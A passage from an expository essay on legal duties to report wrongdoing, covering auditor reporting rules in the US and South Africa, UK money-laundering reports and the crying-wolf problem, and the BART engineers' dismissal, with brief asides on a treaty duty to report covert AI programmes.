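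A factor that makes a big difference in a questionnaire may therefore make a smaller one at work. A questionnaire states the facts and leaves no doubt that something is wrong. The clerk who finds a real invoice has to wonder whether the desks are in another warehouse, and whether his manager will find out who asked. People also like to give answers that make them look good. Vadera and colleagues listed this among the main weaknesses of scenario studies, along with the risk that participants say what researchers seem to want to hear.

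In Rothwell and Baldwin's study of police officers in the US state of Georgia, as summarised by Vadera and colleagues, a friendly or team-minded climate helped to explain whether officers said they would report misconduct, but not how often they had done so. Asking only about intentions would therefore have overstated the value of such a climate. Being a supervisor was the most consistent predictor of both intended and actual reporting.

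Oelrich (2021) points out in *Intention without action?* that the 2005 analysis drew its samples from studies with different designs, and that for some factors it had data on intentions but not on actions. Differences between the studies might therefore explain some of the apparent gap between intention and action.

Oelrich compared hypothetical and real reporting decisions in a single survey of 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia. Broadly the same factors mattered in both, but their strength differed. Employees who considered a hypothetical case underestimated the effects of retaliation and of their employer's compliance measures, such as a designated compliance officer, a code of conduct and training.

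This seems to contradict the 2005 analysis, which found stronger relationships with intentions. The two findings can both be right if people exaggerate the influence of most things, such as their own principles, but fail to imagine practical obstacles and help. Oelrich expected an error of that kind, based on a psychological theory in which behaviour differs from intention when an action turns out to be harder or easier than the person supposed.

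Someone who reads a hypothetical scenario may accept that the law obliges her to report, and answer that she would, without considering who would receive the report or how her manager would react. If people underestimate both the danger of reporting and the value of having a compliance officer to talk to, a scenario study will make a duty without a reporting channel look more effective than it would be in a hostile workplace.

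Oelrich's survey also weakens the rival explanation that role reporters might report more because they tend to be more senior. He found no sign that status and power within the organisation made people more likely to report. Other studies, including the one in Georgia, did find an effect of rank, so the question is open.

Researchers keep asking people whether they would report wrongdoing partly because real whistleblowers are hard to find. Oelrich cites a study by Park and Lewis, who needed four years to identify and contact 127 of them.

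Feldman and Lobel found a related problem in their data. Participants overwhelmingly thought that ethics would influence their own decision to report more than it would influence other people's. They also tended to overestimate the influence of their morals and underestimate the influence of money. People who predict their behaviour by consulting their conscience will therefore probably overstate how often they would report.

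The eight versions of the survey can still be compared if participants exaggerated their willingness to report to the same extent in all of them. A duty would then still rank above a small reward, even though fewer people would report in real life under either than said they would. The ranking would be less reliable if the duty encouraged exaggeration. A participant who reads that the law requires a report can easily tell which answer is respectable, but an offer of a small reward gives no such hint.

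## External auditors who must tell the authorities

Some external auditors have had a legal duty to report for many years, so researchers can study what they did instead of asking what they would do. In both the United States and South Africa, an auditor who finds certain illegal acts at a client must make sure a regulator learns of them. American law lets the company avoid a report by correcting the problem, but South African law does not, so we would expect auditors in South Africa to report more often even if they are no braver or more honest.

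### Section 10A in the United States

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, applies to the auditors of companies that file accounts with the SEC. Suppose the furniture company is one of these, and its external auditor finds the false invoice. According to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, he must first tell the appropriate managers and make sure that the board or its audit committee knows. If the company quickly reverses the sale, his duty normally ends there.

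The auditor must report his conclusions to the board if he finds that the illegal act has a material effect on the accounts, that senior managers have not dealt with it properly and in time, and that their failure will probably make him resign or depart from a standard audit report. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC and send him a copy of its notice. If he doesn't receive the copy in that time, he must send his own report to the SEC within one more business day, even if he resigns.

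Under this procedure, the company's directors are supposed to write to the SEC, and the auditor writes only if they don't. If a treaty copied it, the people running a covert programme would be warned before anyone else.

Few reports reach the SEC. It received 29 in more than seven years, 6 by mid-December 1999 and another 23 by May 2003. Its enforcement division handled about 600 cases in a single year, and roughly 140 of them (23 per cent) involved accounting or auditing. The reports it received were often serious. By May 2003 the SEC had brought actions against 8 of the 29 companies and was still investigating 10. It had closed the other 11 without formal action, sometimes because the company was no longer in business or had taken steps that satisfied the SEC.

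The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's national body, thought the number of reports was low mainly because companies usually act once an auditor has told them about a problem. If so, Section 10A works mostly as a threat, and the count leaves out the cases where it succeeds. But the Institute had not studied the question, and some auditors seem to have kept quiet. By May 2003 the SEC had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, about one for every four reports it had received. Five ended in suspensions of one to ten years, one ended in a monetary penalty, and one was still in court.

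### Section 45 in South Africa

South African auditors must report any "reportable irregularity" to their regulator, the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). IRBA's *Revised Guide for Registered Auditors* (2015) quotes the Auditing Profession Act, which defines a reportable irregularity as an unlawful act or omission by someone responsible for managing the organisation. The act or omission must also be fraudulent, be likely to cause material financial loss to the organisation or to people such as its investors and creditors, or materially breach a fiduciary duty (a duty to act in good faith for someone else's benefit).

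Any one of those grounds is enough, so the auditor must report a fraud even if nobody loses money. The auditor also may not offset a loss with a gain. For example, if executives paid a bribe covered by the OECD's anti-bribery convention, the auditor could not excuse it because it won a profitable contract.

The auditor has to report only if the wrongdoer is fairly senior. If the furniture company's sales manager invented the order on his own, the auditor probably does not have to report it, because a sales manager does not run the company or a significant part of it. If the chief executive told him to invent it or knew that he had, the auditor must report it.

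The duty begins as soon as the auditor is satisfied, or has reason to believe, that an irregularity has taken place. He must then write to IRBA "without delay". He may investigate first or take legal advice, but he may not hold the report back to give managers time to fix the problem. Within three days of writing, he must tell the directors and send them a copy.

The auditor then has up to 30 days to try to discuss the report with the directors, hear their side and write to IRBA again. In the second report, he must state one of three things: that there was no irregularity, that it has stopped and the company has taken adequate steps about any loss, or that it is continuing. IRBA passes continuing irregularities to any other appropriate regulator. These rules are in section 45(1) to (4). IRBA has warned that its guide does not reflect the changes Parliament made to subsections 7 and 8 in 2021.

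Even if the company corrects the irregularity, the auditor must mention it in his report on the accounts, unless he decides that there was no irregularity. Anyone who reads the accounts will therefore learn that he went to the regulator.

An audit firm must also make one person responsible for each audit. That person has the duty to report, which avoids the volunteer's dilemma.

An auditor who fails to report risks up to ten years in prison and professional discipline, and investors who lost money because of his silence may be able to sue him. According to a legal opinion in IRBA's guide, a court would convict an auditor who believed there was an irregularity, or who suspected one and deliberately avoided confirming it. It would probably not convict an auditor who carelessly missed the signs, although he might still have to pay damages. Because the Act does not require him to search for irregularities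 beyond his normal audit work, the criminal penalty gives him a strong reason to report what he knows but very little reason to investigate further.

### Why South Africa should get more reports

IRBA appears to receive reports regularly. Its inspectors check samples of them, and IRBA (2025) announced new industry categories for classifying them. Most of the difference from Section 10A probably comes from when each law requires a report.

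The number of reports a regulator receives is a poor measure of how willing auditors are to report fraud. Suppose auditors find 100 frauds by senior executives in the United States and 100 in South Africa, and in 90 of the cases in each country the company corrects the problem as soon as the auditor complains. If every auditor obeys the law, the American regulator receives reports of only the 10 uncorrected cases, while the South African regulator receives reports of all 100. Even if half the South African auditors illegally kept quiet, their regulator would still receive five times as many reports as the American one.

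The American threshold is also higher, because the illegal act must have a material effect on the accounts and management must have failed to deal with it. South Africa's duty is narrower in one respect, because its seniority rule excludes frauds that junior staff commit on their own.

Differences in penalties may widen the gap. A South African auditor who fails to report risks prison, while the seven American actions were civil suits and administrative proceedings. He is also more likely to be caught before the fraud becomes public, because IRBA's inspectors check audit files for signs of irregularities he should have considered. They normally raise an inspection finding if the file does not show how he decided whether to report.

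Fees cannot explain much of the difference, since in both countries the company pays the auditor who may have to report it. But fees may matter more under Section 10A, because an American auditor has to judge whether management has done enough to correct the problem, and a valued client has many opportunities to persuade him that it has. A South African auditor can tell the same client that he has to report.

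Maroun and Wainer argued that the Companies Act of 2008 might seriously weaken South African auditors' duty to report. The Act introduced a different definition of a reportable irregularity. It also effectively exempted most South African companies from having their accounts audited or reviewed, which can leave them with no auditor to make a report.

Researchers have also considered whether the duty has benefits besides catching wrongdoers. *Reportable irregularities and audit quality* (Maroun, 2015) examines how the duty relates to the quality of audits, and *Whistle-blowing by external auditors* (Maroun and Atkins) examines how it relates to the profession's search for legitimacy. For example, an auditor who knows that he may have to justify his silence to an inspector might well keep better records, even if he never files a report.

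### How much fraud auditors expose

Reports to regulators are only one way frauds come to light. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with shareholder lawsuits, removed those that looked frivolous, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to find out who first exposed it. The company's own managers or directors exposed the fraud in 64 cases. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The right-hand column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger settlements and fines.

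| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers (investors who bet on a falling share price) | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulators and other public agencies | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| News media | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| External auditors | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 4.6% | 1.8% |
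| Shareholders | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors exposed 16 of the frauds, fewer than journalists, who had no legal duty to do so and no right to see the books. The researchers estimated that people and organisations were more likely to expose a fraud if they had inside information or stood to gain money or a better career. After allowing for these factors, auditors and the SEC, the two with a legal mandate, were less likely than the others to expose a fraud.

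That result does not mean a duty discourages reporting. Only two of the ten groups had a legal mandate, so anything else that auditors and the SEC have in common could explain the result. Many auditors also take a narrow view of their job. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of one of the four largest accounting firms, who said that an audit attests to the accuracy of accounts "based on information that the company itself provides".

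The 10.5 per cent figure probably understates what auditors contribute. If an auditor persuades a company to confess, the researchers credit the company, and a fraud that an auditor stops early enough never leads to a lawsuit. Reports under Section 10A are confidential, so the researchers could also have credited the SEC with a case that an auditor had reported to it.

Auditors exposed 7 of the 114 frauds (6 per cent) that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, and 9 of the 38 (24 per cent) that ended afterwards. Section 10A was in force before and after the Act, so the duty itself cannot explain the increase. The Act made independent directors responsible for hiring and firing the auditor, gave auditors more work on companies' internal controls and, according to GAO, raised the penalties for failing to report fraud. A new auditing standard required audit teams to discuss at the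 planning stage how a client might commit fraud. These changes came at nearly the same time, soon after the collapse of the energy company Enron had frightened the profession, and Dyck and colleagues could not separate the effects. The percentages are also imprecise because they rest on only 16 cases. Still, they suggest that the same duty can produce very different results depending on who appoints the auditor and what may happen to an auditor who stays silent.

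Many frauds never come to light. In later work, Dyck and other researchers looked at former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which collapsed in 2002. New auditors, regulators, investors and journalists examined these companies closely, and three times as much fraud came to light there as at other companies, according to the Rotman School of Management. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, about two-thirds of fraud normally stays hidden. Auditors exposed 16 of the 216 frauds in the earlier study, or 7 per cent, so their share of all frauds committed would be only 2 or 3 per cent.

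That estimate is reliable only if Andersen's clients were typical, and they may not have been. The earlier paper cites evidence that the quality of Andersen's work had declined before Enron failed, and that badly governed companies tend to choose weaker auditors. If Andersen's clients committed more fraud than other companies did, the estimate overstates the share of fraud that goes undetected at those other companies.

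### Losing the client

A client cannot demote its external auditor, but it can hire another firm. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the 16 auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards. The share was 15 per cent when someone else outside management exposed the fraud, and 5 per cent among large companies generally. In most cases the company, not the auditor, ended the relationship.

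Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $1 million a year from a client for another ten years. If exposing a fraud raises the chance of losing that client from 15 to 50 per cent, it costs the firm $3.5 million on average. The cost is higher if the fraud would otherwise have stayed secret, because the firm would then have had only a 5 per cent chance of losing the client. The true effect may be smaller, since auditors may report mainly when relations with the client have already broken down. It may also be larger, since auditors who expected a heavier loss may have kept quiet and would be missing from the study's data.

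A reputation for honesty did not clearly make up for the loss. Audit firms with more frauds among their clients found it harder to win new clients. Firms that had exposed a fraud seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Silence did not always harm an individual auditor's career either. The SEC suspended an Arthur Andersen partner for improper professional conduct in the audit of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management, and Andersen later promoted him.

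Of the employees who exposed frauds and whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly altered. An audit firm that loses one client usually has many others, so its partners and staff can go on working. In that sense external auditors are better protected than the furniture company's clerk or internal auditor, who depend on a single employer.

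Both countries try to limit what a company gains by dismissing an auditor. An American company that changed its auditor had five business days to file a notice with the SEC, stating any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The SEC received about 2,800 of these notices in its 2002 financial year, roughly half of them because Andersen had stopped auditing public companies. GAO reported that officials reviewed them all. In South Africa, an auditor must send both of his reports to IRBA before he resigns. If the company replaces him while he still only suspects an irregularity, he should tell his successor about the suspicion.

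These rules make it harder to hide a problem by changing auditors, but they do not compensate the auditor who loses the work. An auditor also has none of the legal protection that IRBA describes if someone proves that he made a report maliciously, fraudulently or through negligent work. An honest auditor who has to report "without delay" might reasonably worry that a court will later decide he was negligent.

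### Amjad Rihan and the Dubai gold audit

A firm that is worried about a client may also turn against its own auditor. In 2013 Amjad Rihan, a partner in the Middle East business of the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY), led an audit of Kaloti, a precious-metals dealer in Dubai. This was an "assurance" audit, which examines a company's business practices rather than its accounts, and neither Section 10A nor section 45 applied to it. Any duty he had to report came from professional ethics and local rules.

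Rihan said he discovered that Kaloti was knowingly dealing in gold that had left Morocco coated in silver to evade the country's restrictions on gold exports (Kerr, 2020, *Rihan v. Ernst & Young Global Ltd and others*). He said he also discovered that Kaloti had taken part in cash transactions in gold worth about $5.2 billion in 2012. The EY companies he sued accepted that these facts gave reasonable grounds to suspect money laundering.

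Rihan said he told the Dubai Metals and Commodities Centre, the government body that regulated the trade, and that it then pressured him and EY's Dubai office to make the findings almost invisible. With his manager's encouragement, he took the matter to EY's regional and global leaders. He argued that they had to report the findings immediately to the London Bullion Market Association, an international trade body that acts as an unofficial regulator. EY's side replied that he had invented this obligation and that the Dubai office owed Kaloti a duty of confidence.

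By Rihan's account, EY's leaders dismissed his concerns. He refused to sign the reports in the form they proposed, and EY gave the audit to another accountant, who helped to conceal the findings. Rihan had already left Dubai with his family because he feared for their safety, and he refused when EY told him to go back to work there. He told a non-governmental organisation the gist of what he knew, and in January 2014 he resigned and went to the media. EY's lawyers called him a liar who wanted fame and compensation, and argued that he had caused his own losses by resigning and going public.

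The judge ruled in Rihan's favour in April 2020, finding that EY had helped to cover up the results of the audit (Jones and Hobson, 2020, *EY whistleblower awarded $11 million after suppression of gold audit*, Reuters). The court awarded him $10,843,941 and £117,950, according to *Ernst & Young*, an account by Leigh Day, the solicitors who represented him. He claimed mainly for lost earnings, saying he had found little work after leaving the firm.

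If Rihan's account of the Dubai regulator is right, a legal duty to report to it would have achieved nothing, because he had already done so. He needed to report to someone with no interest in protecting Dubai's gold trade. A law that named such a recipient would have settled whether he had to report to London and made it harder for EY to rely on Kaloti's confidentiality, though it might not have saved his job.

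According to the barristers Romney and Jolly in *Whistleblowers*, the judgment in Rihan's favour created a new duty on employers to provide an "ethically safe" workplace, so that professionals do not lose future work because of misconduct around them. They think the judgment could help people whom British whistleblowing law does not cover, but only in very specific situations. EY withdrew its appeal in December 2020, according to Leigh Day, almost seven years after Rihan resigned.

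## Compliance officers and suspicious transaction reports

Rihan and EY disagreed in court about whether anyone had to report Kaloti to London. For British banks, the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 settles most such questions, because it specifies who must receive a report of suspected money laundering (hiding or handling the proceeds of crime) and makes it a crime not to report. The duty applies to a "regulated sector" that includes banks, casinos, estate agents and many lawyers and accountants.

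Most reports that compliance officers file are about customers. A bank employee who files one usually has her employer's approval, so her position is much easier than Rihan's or an internal auditor's. But the system produces more than 800,000 reports a year, and the duty applies even to people who have no internal reporting channel.

### From a bank cashier to the National Crime Agency

Suppose the furniture company normally receives bank transfers from shops, and a cashier at its bank notices that it has paid in £9,000 in cash every day for a week. A suspicion is enough for her to report it. She tells the bank's nominated officer, the employee chosen to receive such reports, who is often known as the money laundering reporting officer. Once she has done this properly, she has met her legal obligation, according to the Gambling Commission's guidance for the casinos it regulates.

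The nominated officer compares the report with whatever else the bank knows. If the company has just held a cash-only clearance sale, she may decide that nothing is wrong. If it has no retail business, she sends a suspicious activity report to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which fights serious and organised crime. *ECSH33111*, a page of guidance on compliance checks from the tax authority, HMRC, calls for confirmation that the nominated officer is senior enough to work effectively and independently.

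The UK Financial Intelligence Unit, part of the NCA, analyses the reports and passes information to the police and other agencies. If the bank wants to make a suspicious payment, it can also ask the NCA for a defence against a charge of money laundering, which carries up to 14 years in prison. The NCA took an average of 2.8 days to decide these requests in 2024–25, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary for lawyers.

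### The offence of failing to report

Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, the cashier commits an offence if four conditions are met:

1. She knows or suspects that another person is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to know or suspect it.
2. The information came to her in the course of a business in the regulated sector.
3. She can identify the person or say where the money is, or her information may help someone else to do so.
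4. She does not tell the nominated officer or the NCA as soon as is practicable.

Section 334 sets a maximum penalty of five years in prison. The words "reasonable grounds" mean a court can convict someone who had no suspicion but ought to have had one. The government's explanatory notes to section 330 call this a negligence test. It is stricter than the South African rule, under which an auditor who carelessly missed the signs would probably avoid conviction. An employee who suspected nothing is exempt if her employer had not given her the required training. The law also exempts people with a reasonable excuse and lawyers who learned of the matter while giving a client legal advice.

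The nominated officer has a separate duty under section 331, with the same maximum penalty. She commits a crime if the cashier's report gives her reasonable grounds for suspicion and she does not pass it on, so she can't safely ignore the report the way an audit director might ignore a memo.

Prosecutions have been rare, however, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley in *Will the CPS' decision to update its guidance mean an increase in prosecutions...* (2021). The firm was discussing new guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service that lets prosecutors charge someone with failing to report even without enough evidence that any money laundering was planned or took place. The cashier could therefore be charged for ignoring a suspicion that nobody ever confirms.

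### When there is no nominated officer

The cashier must report even if her bank has never appointed a nominated officer. Section 330 lets her report to either a nominated officer or the NCA, so if there is no officer she must go to the NCA herself. Telling her branch manager would not be enough, because an internal report counts only if it goes to someone the employer has nominated to receive it. The wording also lets her go straight to the NCA if she distrusts her bank's nominated officer.

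Most people without a nominated officer are probably sole traders, such as accountants who work alone and have no colleague to report to. Under HMRC's guidance, a supervised sole proprietor counts as his own nominated officer and reports his suspicions directly to the NCA.

Legislators can therefore write a reporting duty that does not depend on an internal channel. The British example is weaker evidence that employees would obey such a duty in a hostile workplace, because the accountant is reporting a client and has no manager who could punish him. He can also report online to an agency in his own country.

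### Secrecy and legal protection

British money-laundering law requires much more secrecy than the American and South African rules for auditors. Under section 333A, the cashier commits an offence if she reveals that someone has made a report and doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. Revealing the investigation can also be an offence. Lawyers call both offences "tipping off", and each carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The law allows some disclosures within a firm and between institutions.

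The ban also applies to people who have not made a report. The law firm Mishcon de Reya describes such a case in *R v Osmond [2026]* (2026). William Osmond, a solicitor, had acted for a client who lent £4 million towards a house in London. In June 2018, a Serious Fraud Office investigator phoned Osmond to ask about the loan. The next day, Osmond phoned the client about the enquiries, and within a week he had travelled to Malta, where the client lived. He also gave the investigator a forged engagement letter, backdated by five years.

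Osmond argued that the wider investigation was already public, and that he had learned of the enquiries from the authorities rather than in the course of his business. A jury convicted him of tipping off and forgery, and he received a nine-month suspended sentence. The Court of Appeal refused him leave to appeal. It held that an enquiry into one transaction could count as an investigation even if it was part of a larger one, and that it did not matter who had told Osmond about the enquiry.

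Secrecy probably protects the cashier from reprisals by customers she has reported, but it also prevents her from defending herself. Mishcon de Reya notes that professionals who have made a report may be unable to explain the resulting delay to a client. If the furniture company complains that the bank is holding up its wages, she may have to take the blame for poor service.

The Act also protects the reporter from some legal claims. Under section 337, a report does not breach any restriction on disclosing information, so the furniture company could not sue her for breach of confidence. According to the government's explanatory notes, this protection extends to people outside the regulated sector who report voluntarily. Section 338 rules out civil liability for people who report, in good faith, property that they would otherwise commit an offence by handling.

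These two sections deal with what a person discloses. They do not prohibit an employer from dismissing her or moving her to a worse job, so any protection against that has to come from employment law.

### Pressure on the nominated officer

Suppose the furniture company is the bank's biggest customer in the region, and the regional director wants to keep it. If the nominated officer reports the company and its payments are held up, the company may move its account, and the director may blame her at her next appraisal. If she stays silent and the police later find that the company was laundering money, the state can prosecute her, and although the bank could pay a fine for her, she would have to serve any prison sentence herself.

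A compliance officer who files a report will probably soon displease the director, whereas prosecution for staying silent is unlikely and may be years away. But she cannot be sure her silence will stay hidden, because the cashier knows about the internal report. In its guidance, the Gambling Commission also asks casinos to record all their internal enquiries about a report, partly in case law enforcement investigates later. A bank that does the same creates evidence against an officer who does not pass a report on.

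ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, a guide for accountants, recommends that the officer be senior enough to enforce her decisions when others challenge them. A junior officer may have to ask a director's permission for decisions that the law makes her responsible for. In November 2025 the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body that writes guidance for financial firms, proposed clarifying these officers' responsibilities, according to TLT's *Joint Money Laundering Steering Group (JMLSG) Consultation*.

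The officer is in a worse position if she suspects the director himself. Section 330 covers laundering by any other person, so she may have to report him, and she could commit a crime by warning him. Yet her employer appointed her and can replace her. She may have little to gain by reporting, especially in the United States, which limits whistleblower awards to compliance staff.

An officer who fears both her employer and the state may report small customers on slight suspicion, because losing them would hardly affect the bank, but hesitate to report large ones. She would then file many reports but leave out some of the most important cases.

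### Who sends the reports

The National Crime Agency received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. Nearly 98 per cent came through its new online system. The table shows the largest sectors and a few of the professions that used it.

| Sector | Reports through the new system | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 725,382 | 83.7% |
| Financial services | 87,708 | 10.1% |
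| Virtual assets, such as cryptocurrency | 14,153 | 1.6% |
| Gambling | 7,491 | 0.9% |
| Accountancy | 6,058 | 0.7% |
| Legal | 3,392 | 0.4% |
| Property | 890 | 0.1% |

Private individuals, who generally have no duty to report, sent 483 reports through the old and new systems combined, or about one in every 1,800 reports. The duty does not explain the whole difference, because banks also process a huge number of payments and employ people to look for suspicious ones, while a private individual may rarely see anyone else's finances and might call the police instead if something seemed wrong.

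The figures for lawyers suggest that access to evidence strongly affects how much a profession reports. Solicitors sent 2,189 reports through the new system, and barristers sent two. Both professions can come under the Act, but solicitors often handle their clients' money and barristers usually don't. Barristers may also learn more of what they know in legally privileged circumstances, which would exempt them from reporting it.

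Some people also gain legal protection by reporting. Of the solicitors' 2,189 reports, 1,286 (59 per cent) were requests for a defence against money-laundering charges, compared with 5 per cent of reports from banks with a full licence. A solicitor who is about to complete a house purchase with suspicious money needs this defence, so she has a strong reason to report even if she thinks nobody would prosecute her for failing to do so. A duty to report a covert AI programme would provide no such benefit unless the treaty also protected staff from punishment for their own work on it.

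### Crying wolf

A nominated officer risks prison if she fails to report a suspicion, but she faces no comparable penalty for an honest report that turns out to be unnecessary. Reporting too much is therefore safer for her. The economist Előd Takáts called this problem "crying wolf" and modelled how heavy fines could make banks' reports less informative.

In a simplified version of the model, a bank sees warning signs but can't be certain which payments involve laundering. Let p be the probability, given those signs, that a particular payment involves laundering. Each report costs the bank k in staff time. If the bank doesn't report a payment that did involve laundering, the authorities discover this with probability d and impose a fine F. The expected fine for not reporting is therefore p × d × F, and the bank saves money by reporting whenever p is greater than k/(dF), a threshold that falls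 as the fine rises.

Suppose the signs of laundering are very strong for 20 of a bank's customer payments, strong for another 100, weak for 1,000 and very weak for 10,000. Each group contains 10 of the bank's 40 laundering payments. A report costs £50, and the authorities discover one missed case in ten. The police have time to investigate 100 reports, and they have to choose at random if all the reports look alike to them.

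| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if p is above | Reports | Laundering cases reported | Cases the police can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 25% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| £20,000 | 2.5% | 120 | 20 | 17 |
| £200,000 | 0.25% | 1,120 | 30 | 3 |
| £2 million | 0.025% | 11,120 | 40 | Fewer than 1 |

Raising the fine from £2,000 to £20,000 helps, because the bank reports more cases and the police can still investigate most of its reports. Any further increase does harm. With a fine of £2 million, the bank reports every payment, innocent or not, so its reports don't help the police decide which ones to investigate.

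The government could correct this by lowering the fine or by making reports more expensive. If each report cost the bank £500 instead of £50, a fine of £200,000 would produce the same 120 reports as a fine of £20,000 did before. But it is odd to charge someone for a report the law requires, and a fee would be a poor idea for individual employees who already expect to suffer for speaking up.

The 2021 prosecution guidance could make over-reporting worse. In the model, an officer is never punished for failing to report an innocent payment. But if prosecutors can charge her without enough evidence of laundering, she has a reason to report suspicious-looking payments even when she thinks they are probably innocent.

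The model overstates the harm from weak reports if the police can tell them from strong ones. A bank could mark its most serious reports, and investigators could search the rest by name when a suspect turns up in another case. A weak report about the furniture company might then be useful years later. The harm depends on how much police attention the weak reports take up, and better software could reduce that.

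A treaty could have the same problem if it threatened AI safety staff with long prison sentences for failing to report. Staff at declared laboratories might report every training run that seemed slightly unusual, and inspectors could miss the one report from a covert programme.

### How many reports prove useful

British officials can show that some reports help take money from criminals. The government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* estimated that suspicious activity reports helped deny criminals £230.4 million in the financial year ending 2023, or 36 per cent of all assets denied that year. A separate analysis found that requests for a defence led to criminals being denied £272.6 million in the same year. The two figures may overlap, so they can't simply be added. In 2024–25, 57,666 such requests led to a record £382.6 million being denied, according to the Insolvency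 Practitioners Association in *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026).

At least some of the reports reveal new cases. In the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024), the head of the agency's intelligence unit cited a 61 per cent increase in refused requests in cases that were new to law enforcement.

These figures measure money, so they don't show what share of the reports were useful. A few large seizures could account for most of the total while hundreds of thousands of reports were of no use. Many reports could also have been useful without adding to the total, since a report may help to identify a suspect but not lead to a seizure.

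The share of reports passed to police over possible terrorist financing gives a rough indication of how useful reports from different sources are. In 2024–25 the NCA passed 1,101 reports to counter-terrorism police, about one in 790 of those it received. Among reports sent through the new system, it passed on 4 per cent of those from private individuals (20 of 477) and 0.09 per cent of those from fully licensed banks (449 of 508,817).

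The gap fits the crying-wolf model if people without a duty report only what seems serious to them. But private individuals may also notice different things, such as a relative's sudden interest in an extremist group, and police interest does not prove that a suspicion was right. The banks' reports also had value. Only a tiny share of them went to counter-terrorism police, but those police still received more than twenty times as many reports from banks as from private individuals.

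## Engineers at Boeing and the duty to protect the public

British law specifies who should receive a bank cashier's report of a suspicion. American engineers have a broader duty to report danger, but under their professional code they must work out for themselves whom to tell. Boeing is a useful test because some of its engineers have a second duty, to check the company's aircraft on behalf of the government.

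### What the code asks of an engineer

The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone endangers life or property by overruling an engineer's judgment, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". An engineer whose employer insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

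The code also requires engineers to act as faithful agents of their employers and to keep their employers' information confidential unless the law or the code authorises or requires disclosure. Internal auditors' standards leave reporting outside the organisation to the law and the employer's policy, so an engineer who goes to a regulator has more professional backing than an auditor who does the same. According to a report on flood defences that NSPE hosts on its website, the duty to protect the public outranks confidentiality and even "the natural desire to keep one's job".

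The engineer still has to decide which authority is appropriate and whether the danger is serious enough to report. In a case that NSPE put to its members, an engineer rejected a shipment of products and his supervisor overruled him. After he went to senior managers, the supervisor fired him for insubordination, and he then wrote to a federal agency about the threat to the public. The supervisor was also a professional engineer, so the same code applied to both men, but it could not be used to determine which of them was right about the shipment. A professional society also cannot order a company to reinstate someone.

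### The BART engineers

Three engineers discovered this in 1972 while working on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit railway. In *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*, Unger pieced the case together from more than 40 letters, memos, reports and news articles.

Westinghouse was building the railway's automatic train control system under a $26 million contract. Hjortsvang, a systems engineer, thought that nobody at BART was supervising this work properly, and from April 1969 he sent his superiors five memos about it. In one report he predicted that, in full operation, a failure of the system would stop a train every three and a half hours on average. His managers made no significant response. Blankenzee, a programmer who worked with him, received vague replies and was warned not to become a "troublemaker". Bruder, an electrical engineer in another department, had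 no more success with his own managers.

In late 1971 they took their concerns to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board, who told other directors and later the press. The board backed its managers by a large majority in February 1972. The managers then identified the three engineers and, in early March, told them to resign or be fired. They refused, and BART dismissed them without giving written reasons. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang said the general manager had accused them of disloyalty. Blankenzee alleged that BART officials had discouraged other employers from hiring him.

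That October, three weeks after passenger service began, the control system failed and a train overran the station at Fremont, injuring several people. Independent studies broadly confirmed what the engineers had said.

Looking for faults was part of these men's work. BART mostly ignored them while they wrote only to their own superiors, and dismissed them after they went over their superiors' heads. Unger thought their conduct fully consistent with the code, although they had made one serious mistake in falsely denying to managers that they were behind Helix's intervention. The denial later weakened their lawsuit.

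The California Society of Professional Engineers responded quickly but could do little. It began to study the case as soon as Bruder phoned its president, just before the board's public meeting. BART's top managers refused to meet its representatives. The society's report to the state senate led to an investigation by the legislature, which criticised the management of the project but never mentioned the three men. The society also took first steps towards a court case on their behalf, then dropped the idea.

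Some members even got into trouble for helping. According to IEICE, a Japanese institute of electronics engineers, the California society's leadership censured its local chapter for criticising other engineers, which the society's code of ethics prohibited. The leadership later withdrew the censure and commended the chapter. NSPE's current code prohibits only untruthful or malicious attacks on other engineers. Anderson (1974), who had written the society's report on BART, asked in *Ethical professionals without support* whether engineering societies could protect members who put public safety first, and wrote that the answer "probably is no".

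In January 1975, almost three years after the dismissals, the IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, gave stronger help by filing a brief in the engineers' lawsuit. The IEEE argued that an engineer's employment contract includes an unwritten promise to protect the public, so an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. BART soon offered to settle. The engineers had claimed $885,000, but they were short of money and unsure of winning, so they accepted a reported $75,000, according to Unger, or $75,000 each, according to IEICE. Because they settled, no court ruled on the IEEE's argument in their case. ETHW's *An Input to the Task Force Looking into IEEE Ethics*, a critical paper on the society's record, counts three major cases before 2005 in which the IEEE supported an engineer, each time after the employer had fired the engineer.

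### Working for Boeing and for the regulator

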